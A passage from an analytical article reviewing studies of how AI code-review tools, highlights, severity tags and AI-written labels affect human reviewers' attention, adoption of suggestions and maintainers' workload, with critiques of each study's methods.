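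The trial tested the extra reviewer and the pre-merge warning together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The paper is also unclear about whether the control group saw the highlighted snippets. It says that control changes went through the standard review process and that highlights appeared on any change above the threshold, which suggests that both groups saw them. But it also treats the visible risk signal as part of the new procedure. Either way, the trial can't isolate the effect of the highlights, because they were either shown to both groups or introduced along with the rest of the new procedure.

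A bigger problem is that the study's outcome measure is the model's own risk score. Authors who rewrote a change until it scored below the threshold no longer needed the extra approval, so they had a good reason to lower the score. The rewriting may have made the change safer, or it may only have removed whatever raised the score. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score is not the same as fewer incidents, and they didn't count incidents.

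Authors also abandoned 13.09% more of their changes under the new procedure. The paper bases its main measure on merged versions, so the share below the threshold could rise simply because authors dropped some of the riskiest changes. Dropping a dangerous change may well be the right decision, but authors can do it without anyone finding a defect.

A second trial casts some doubt on whether the score reflects how closely people review. It compared two ways of choosing the extra reviewer, using 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%, all under the new procedure. Reviewers chosen the newer way spent 10.79% longer viewing each change, but the share of changes that ended below the threshold didn't differ significantly (p = 0.59). In the extra time, reviewers may have caught problems that the score doesn't measure, or they may have caught very little.

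Neither trial measured what happened to the other 95% of changes. The extra reviewers presumably had other work, and if they spent less time on ordinary changes as a result, they could have missed more defects in them. Reviewers would then be neglecting whole changes, much as they may neglect unflagged lines within a single pull request.

### Uncertain code and wrong code

A tool could also highlight individual words and symbols. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested two ways of choosing what to highlight. Their 30 participants, all employees of one large technology company, were asked to fix short programs written by OpenAI's Codex model, not to review a colleague's change. Each person worked on three programs, one without highlights and one with each kind of highlight, for up to ten minutes per program.

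The first kind marked the tokens that Codex was least likely to generate. A token's probability often doesn't show whether the code is right. A new variable can have dozens of acceptable names, so any one of them may have a low probability without being wrong. A model can also assign a high probability to a mistake. The second kind marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

In one program, Codex added an unwanted "0" to the end of every answer. Highlighting based on probability marked correct words such as "if" and "return", while highlighting based on likely edits marked only the "0".

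| Average result | No highlights | Least probable tokens | Tokens most likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens brought no benefit on any measure. With the other kind of highlighting, people finished significantly faster than with improbable tokens highlighted, and added significantly fewer characters than with no highlights. They also finished faster than with no highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

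However, the successful highlights relied on information that no tool has for a new pull request. To create them, the researchers had other programmers fix the same three programs and then marked whatever at least four out of six had edited, so the highlights were close to an answer key. The experiment therefore shows what accurate highlights might achieve. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a company could train a general version on records of how its programmers edit AI-written code.

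Participants followed the marks selectively. They edited 65% of the tokens marked as likely to need editing, compared with 47% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. For tokens marked as improbable, the figures were 26% and 23%. One participant ignored the highlights on improbable tokens completely because they were so frequent that they became noise.

Participants in the experiment also seem to have made more edits in the highlighted places without making fewer elsewhere. Those who saw the likely edits highlighted edited 13% of the unmarked tokens. Working backwards from the published averages, people without highlights edited about 13% of those same tokens. This estimate is approximate because the mix of programs differed slightly between conditions. People without highlights edited 21% of all tokens, but that figure includes the tokens most in need of editing.

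This is mildly encouraging, but the unmarked code contained few bugs for people to neglect. One was in the program with the unwanted "0", where deleting that character was enough to pass the supplied tests but left a fault that appeared only with an unusual input. Three of the nine people who saw the "0" highlighted left that fault in, compared with three of ten who saw the improbable tokens highlighted and two of eleven who saw no highlights. The three who left it in after seeing the "0" highlighted submitted soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average. This could be satisfaction of search, but with so few people it could just as easily be chance.

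Some participants complained that a highlight showed them where to look but not whether to delete something or add to it. An AI review comment gives that information, but it is sometimes wrong.

### Severity tags and confidence scores

Copilot's "High", "Medium" and "Low" tags and the coloured markers in Anthropic's tool add a cue to a comment. No published experiment appears to have tested whether severity tags or confidence scores on AI review comments change what reviewers find or accept. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for related tests of which supporting evidence improves the review of AI-written pull requests. Its candidates include records of the code's origin, validation logs and a second AI's review.

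Severity and confidence are easy to confuse. A severity tag indicates how much damage a defect would do if it existed, not how likely it is to exist. A comment about leaked passwords should be tagged "High" even if the AI is probably mistaken. A reviewer who takes "High" to mean "almost certainly right" could accept a bad edit because of an accurate tag.

A confidence score would address this confusion if comments scored at 80% were right about 80% of the time. Reviewers might still find the number hard to use. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants a mock-up with one overall score for a whole program, and most reacted badly. One said that any program scored below 100% would still need debugging. They strongly preferred shading on particular parts of the code to seeing exact probabilities.

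Both kinds of label rank only what the AI has already flagged. They could help reviewers choose which comments to check first, but they can't help them find defects the AI missed.

### Code labelled as AI-written

Projects increasingly ask contributors to disclose when an AI wrote part of a change. A label marking particular lines as AI-written can prompt reviewers to look there. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and Copilot existed, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a made-up tool called CodeForgeAI. Each of the seven segments carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in gaze between labelled and unlabelled segments couldn't come from the code.

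The researchers measured how long participants' eyes rested on a segment (fixations) and how far they jumped between rests (saccades). Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than reading line by line.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer. They spent about 5 extra seconds on a six-line segment that took 15 seconds on average, and about 15 extra seconds (60% more) on a more complicated 25-line segment. The label made no meaningful difference for very short segments. The jumps in participants' gaze hardly changed in length, with an interval from about 7% shorter to 10% longer. The researchers conclude that people spent more time on labelled code but didn't review it more thoroughly.

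That conclusion relies heavily on treating jump length as a measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a function twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length, but most people would call the second reading extra scrutiny. A better test would be whether the extra time helped participants find more faults. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't count how many each participant found, and they told participants they wouldn't assess their performance.

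It's also not certain that the mention of AI caused the longer looks. The label was a highlighted block that included the prompt supposedly used to generate the code, and unlabelled segments had neither the highlight nor a prompt. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, some as background and others as a specification to check the code against, which for some meant looking back and forth between the two. A label with the same highlight and a human author's description of the task might have held their attention just as long.

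Reviewers had at most ten minutes per file, so time spent on labelled code could have left less time for the rest. The reported gaze measures cover only the seven segments and don't show whether this happened. The paper cites an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when a patch appeared to be machine-made. A label might therefore also move attention to parts of the change it doesn't mark.

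Labels can also change what people look for. Participants who trusted AI more tended to check labelled code for readability and consistent style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on its logic. Twenty of the 32 said the label made no difference to how they reviewed, but they tended to give labelled code a little extra attention, which the researchers describe as unconscious.

A less prominent label had no detectable effect on reviewers' opinions at Microsoft. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 of the company's engineers each review four pieces of code. A short description of each piece stated whether its author had used AI, and a separate label gave the author's rank. Disclosing AI use did not detectably change how the engineers rated the code and its author or how many comments they wrote. The experiment was large enough to rule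 out a penalty as big as one that an earlier study found at a Chinese technology company. Labels on suggested revisions also had no clear effect.

Some of the engineers may have overlooked the disclosure. They mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code labelled as AI-assisted and in 7 of 236 on the rest, so at least a few had noticed. Nearly all of them used AI to write code, and may have seen nothing unusual in it. The Microsoft label applied to a whole piece of code, so it couldn't direct anyone to particular lines. Reviewers could also look at labelled code for longer and still reach the same opinion of it.

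Engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the label named a junior author instead of a very senior one. They wrote about as many comments either way, so the label may have changed their opinions without changing how closely they looked at the code. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but the paper doesn't report whether either label affected how many the engineers found. Gherald scores authors on their experience with the project rather than their job title, but the score could also encourage reviewers to judge code by who wrote it.

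## What has been observed in working projects?

In most experiments on programmers so far, apart from Meta's trials, people reviewed unfamiliar code for an hour or two, usually with a tool they had never used before. In a working project, people see the same tool's comments every day for months and have to keep working with the code afterwards. Open-source projects on GitHub keep public records of their reviews, which researchers can search for habits that a short experiment would miss.

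The records show who commented on which lines and when, what edits followed, and whether the project merged the change. They don't show where anyone looked or which defects went unnoticed, so they can't be used to calculate *k* or *u*.

In studies at Google and Atlassian, most AI review comments had no direct feedback from developers. Google's AutoCommenter is an AI tool that checks code against the company's best-practice documents. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that developers gave explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, on about 10% of its comments in code review. At Atlassian, more than 4,000 engineers have used an AI reviewer called RovoDev for over a year. *HalluJudge* (2026) drew on 2,000 of RovoDev's comments and had developer feedback for 557. When there is no feedback, researchers have to infer developers' opinions from what happened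 to the code.

### Projects adopt about one in six AI suggestions

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* covers 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code, from 2022 to November 2025. AI agents started 56% of them. The researchers counted a suggested edit as adopted only if a later change moved the line closer to the suggestion than to the original code, and the project then merged the pull request with that change still in place.

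| Suggested edits | Made by people | Adopted | Made by AI agents | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25,673 | 56.5% | 88,011 | 16.6% |
| Code improvements | 20,166 | 59.2% | 53,501 | 16.8% |
| Defects | 616 | 53.7% | 33,019 | 16.7% |

The overall gap in adoption rates is 39.9 percentage points, but the AI agents made more than three times as many suggestions, so projects adopted around 14,500 from each group. For defects, adopted AI suggestions outnumber people's by about 17 to 1. That ratio exaggerates the difference in bugs caught, because people attached an edit to only a fifth of the conversations they started and may have described many bugs in words. AI comments can still contribute a good deal despite their low adoption rate, but somebody has to deal with about six AI suggestions for each one the project uses, compared with fewer than two from people.

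The researchers sampled 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply, to find out why projects turn suggestions down. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of cases, for example because it would have broken the program. In 24.0%, somebody fixed the problem another way, and in 16.4% the suggestion was unnecessary. In another 11.2%, somebody said they had fixed the problem, but the researchers found no matching edit. Most of the rest involved preferences or postponed work.

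In about a third of the sample (24.0% plus 11.2%), the comment seems to have identified something worth fixing even though nobody used its edit. The recall formula counts a reviewer who accepts the diagnosis but asks for a better fix as having kept the flag. The adoption rate is therefore lower than *k* would be, even before accounting for suggestions that deserved rejection.

The 28.7% isn't an error rate for AI reviewers. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that AI agents started ended with the agent's own comment, and people may be more likely to answer a wrong suggestion than a trivial one. The figure also depends largely on developers' replies, and some developers may have been mistaken.

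Comments that get no reply are harder to interpret. When an AI agent commented on human-written code, about a quarter of the conversations had no reply but were followed by a related change to the code. Roughly 60% had neither a reply nor a related change. Someone may have read those comments and judged them not worth the trouble, or nobody may have read them.

The paper also warns that adopted AI suggestions made code slightly longer and more complex. They added 0.24 lines on average, compared with 0.09 for people's suggestions. Both increases are tiny, and the two groups of suggestions had different purposes. About 38% of the AI suggestions concerned defects, compared with 2% of people's, and fixing a defect often means adding a check.

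### Why did reviewers in the laboratory keep so much more?

In the GPT-4 experiment, participants kept 89% of the issues the AI raised. They were reviewers deciding whether a comment belonged in their review, whereas on GitHub the person who acts on a suggestion is usually the author, who has to decide whether to change the code. Because these decisions differ, the 89% figure doesn't show that laboratory participants are more gullible than working developers.

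In the experiment, a comment also stayed in the review unless it was removed, whereas a suggestion on GitHub goes unused unless the author adopts it. An author can usually ignore an AI agent and still get the change merged, but a human colleague who wants an edit can withhold approval until the author makes it.

Habit may widen the gap, because someone who has read a hundred weak comments from a tool has a reason to skim the next one. Participants in the experiment had no such history with GPT-4's reviews.

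Two company rollouts suggest that the setting matters a lot. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company implemented 73.8% of the comments from the AI reviewer CodeReviewBot. Google estimated that developers resolved about 40% of AutoCommenter's comments. Both tools predate most of the AI agents in the open-source study, so better technology is unlikely to explain the higher rates. A company can tell its staff to answer every comment, or tune a tool to its own rules. The measures also differ, because both companies counted comments that led to any suitable change, while the open-source study counted only specific edits.

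All of these rates cover only flagged code, so they can't show whether reviewers neglected the rest.

AI comments can also influence the code before human review begins. In the CodeReviewBot rollout, developers made 88 sets of edits after the bot had commented but before any human reviewer had. Reviewers then saw code that the AI had already helped to change, so the review records don't show what they would have found in the original version.

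The average time to close a pull request also rose 42% after CodeReviewBot was introduced, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so harder changes or a shortage of reviewers could have caused the increase.

### Copilot and the maintainers' workload

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied maintainers, the people who decide what an open-source project merges, after GitHub introduced Copilot's reviewer in February 2025. Their data cover 3,937 projects written mainly in Python, over the two years to February 2026. They compared 689 maintainers who began to get Copilot reviews during that time with 1,902 who did not.

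Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose maintainers who adopt Copilot go from 10 pull requests a month to 14, while those who haven't adopted it go from 10 to 12 over the same months. The method attributes 2 of the 4 extra pull requests to Copilot, on the assumption that both groups' monthly pull requests would otherwise have increased by the same number.

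| Outcome | Estimated change after adopting Copilot's reviewer |
|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed per maintainer | +10% |
| Review comments per pull request | +14% |
| Pull requests from human accounts | +8% |
| Pull requests from bot accounts | +5% |
| Lines added per human pull request | −14% |
| Files changed per human pull request | −34% |

The averages don't show how the effect changed over time. The number of pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, returned to its old level and eventually fell below the comparison group's, while the number from bots rose steadily. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot makes review more efficient but adds to the maintenance burden, because it leads people and bots to submit more pull requests.

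The extra burden looks small in absolute terms. A typical maintainer in the sample reviewed only one or two pull requests a month, so the increase is roughly a quarter of a pull request a month. The rise in comments is harder to assess because the paper's definition is unclear about whether Copilot's own comments count. If they do, part of the 14% rise is Copilot's output, but if they don't, the result counts against the idea that people stop commenting once an AI has commented. The study didn't measure how long maintainers spent reviewing.

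The main rival explanation is the growth of AI-written code. The comparison group accounts for growth that affected both groups equally, but maintainers who turn on an AI reviewer may work on projects whose contributors adopted AI coding tools sooner. Those contributors would submit more pull requests whether or not Copilot reviewed them. The researchers can't check this because they classify pull requests by account and don't know how much AI help a human contributor had.

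The bots don't help separate the two explanations, because most of them were programs that make routine changes by fixed rules. AI coding agents accounted for only 13 of the 119 bot accounts and 1.7% of all pull requests.

Timing is another problem. Maintainers may turn to Copilot because pull requests are piling up, and a first Copilot review is also more likely to fall in a busy month. The researchers exclude the first pull request that Copilot reviewed for each maintainer, but they keep the rest of that month. The data could therefore show a jump in the first month and then a return to normal even if Copilot had no effect on contributors. A second analysis, which allows for maintainers switching Copilot on and off, reportedly finds the same pattern. However, it marks its estimate for human pull requests as highly significant, which can't be right because the standard error (0.234) is larger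 than the estimate (0.216).

To study merging, Xu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same project. At any given moment, a project was 4.2% more likely to merge a person's pull request with a Copilot review than a pull request without one. For bots' pull requests with a Copilot review, the chance was 21.5% lower. But the comparison group included pull requests from both people and bots. If projects merge bots' pull requests more slowly anyway, the 21.5% drop could appear even if Copilot's reviews had no effect. A similar problem could explain the 4.2% increase for people's pull requests.

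If the gain is real, Copilot may have helped authors fix problems early, leaving less for the maintainer to do. Maintainers may instead have treated a clean Copilot review as a reason to stop looking, which would be automation bias. The gain was smaller for larger pull requests, as one might expect if reviewers still had to read large changes themselves, but that isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

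GitHub records the line each comment belongs to, so a researcher could count people's comments on unflagged lines before and after a project adopts Copilot, and then look for bugs that surfaced after release. Neither the Copilot study nor *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports those counts.

### Fewer comments for each line of code

Human comments per thousand lines have fallen by more than half since early 2024 in the open-source AI projects that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* tracked. The number of lines has also changed, so the drop may not mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention.

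The median regular contributor to these projects submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. If the number of comments had stayed the same, comments per thousand lines would have fallen to about 35% of their old level. The actual figures were 36% for pull requests with signs of AI use and 46% for the others. This comparison is rough because the growth figure is a median for one group of contributors, while the comment rates cover many more people. But it suggests that people may be writing about as many comments as before and spreading them over far more code.

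The share of pull requests that receive a human review has also stayed fairly steady. It remained at about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use and was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with them, but that gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but less than 30% later.

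Even if the comment rate falls because there is more code, each line could still be getting less attention. But the decline is weak evidence about AI comments, because the paper doesn't link it to AI reviewers and the growth in code could account for most of it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids some of these problems by following the same people over time. It analysed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

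The paper attributes the change to habit under a growing workload. People may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, so that more of its work deserved approval. The researchers point out that the typical pull request didn't get smaller, but a pull request can become easier to review without getting smaller. The reviewers were also judging AI-written code, and someone who trusts an agent's code won't necessarily trust an AI's comments on a colleague's code.

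By contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. Both findings can be true, since more pull requests could receive a human review while each reviewer becomes easier to satisfy. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their results depend on whether the developer who asked the agent for the code counts as an independent reviewer or as the author. That choice determines whether agents' pull requests are found to get more or less independent review than human-written ones.

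### When the only recorded reviewer is an AI

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined who reviews AI-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects, then compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the projects that had both.

| Pull requests | Had a recorded review | Of those, AI only | People only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
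| AI-written, all popular projects | 39% | 59% | 10% | 31% |
| AI-written, projects with both kinds | 71% | 58% | 8% | 34% |
| Human-written, same projects | 65% | 53% | 25% | 22% |

In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in reviewing 30% of all AI-written pull requests and 31% of all human-written ones. Of the human-written pull requests that had a review, more than half received comments only from AI systems. AI-only review therefore seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code, so the first row may not mean that people have left AI-written code in particular for other AI systems to check. However, Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or complexity of the changes.

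About 26% of people's comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Including these instructions in a count of human comments would overstate how much people had evaluated the code.

Other human reviews are missing from the data because the researchers couldn't identify reviewers who approved a change without commenting. If an AI leaves three comments and a colleague then approves the pull request without writing anything, the pull request counts as AI-only, whether the colleague read the whole change, only the three flagged places, or nothing. These reviews differ greatly in what they would show about anchoring.

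### What practitioners say

Practitioners do talk about what happens during silent reviews. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to label claims in 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, then mapped the causes and effects that the writers described. The most common account is that AI tools produce code faster than people can review it, so reviewers skim or approve changes they haven't properly read. Several writers add that reviewers are less careful with AI-written code because it looks so clean.

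Some of these writers say AI reviewers clear away routine problems and leave people free to think about design, while others say they catch style problems but miss serious faults and give false confidence. One described a tool that might confidently report a security hole in a safe database query. Agarwal and colleagues describe the effect of fully automated review on code quality and security as contested, and don't try to settle the question.

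Some developers say they deliberately read less, letting the AI check individual lines while they concentrate on what a change is meant to do. As one put it, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." Reviewing this way would lower *u* for bugs that only a close reading reveals, but the team might accept this if its AI reviewer catches most of them. The researchers also note that developers may gradually lose their understanding of the code even when they review its design carefully.

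These accounts are useful mainly for suggesting explanations. Some come from companies that sell review tools, and an AI may have written others. People who find AI comments mildly helpful also have less reason to write about them. A claim that appears in hundreds of posts could still be wrong, particularly if it is about what the writer failed to notice.

Alami et al. (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, studied how engineers respond to feedback from colleagues and from a language model. The engineers described accountability for quality as shared with the team, much like a social contract, when colleagues reviewed their code, but they felt accountable only to their own standards when a language model did. One engineer was willing to consider a review from ChatGPT as long as it helped him improve.

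This may help explain the low adoption of AI suggestions. An author who ignores a colleague's comment may have to justify that to someone they work with every day, while nobody is offended if they ignore Copilot. Authors with high standards might still act on good AI comments, but others face little pressure to do so.

Alami et al. report how engineers feel about their own code, but it is less clear how an AI's comments affect a reviewer's sense of responsibility for someone else's. A reviewer might feel that the AI has taken over part of the job and check the rest less carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites an older experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. One writer in the collection of posts similarly claims that code reviews improve when a team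 refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse. A team that counts Copilot's approval towards the required number may weaken this accountability, because one fewer person has to approve the change.
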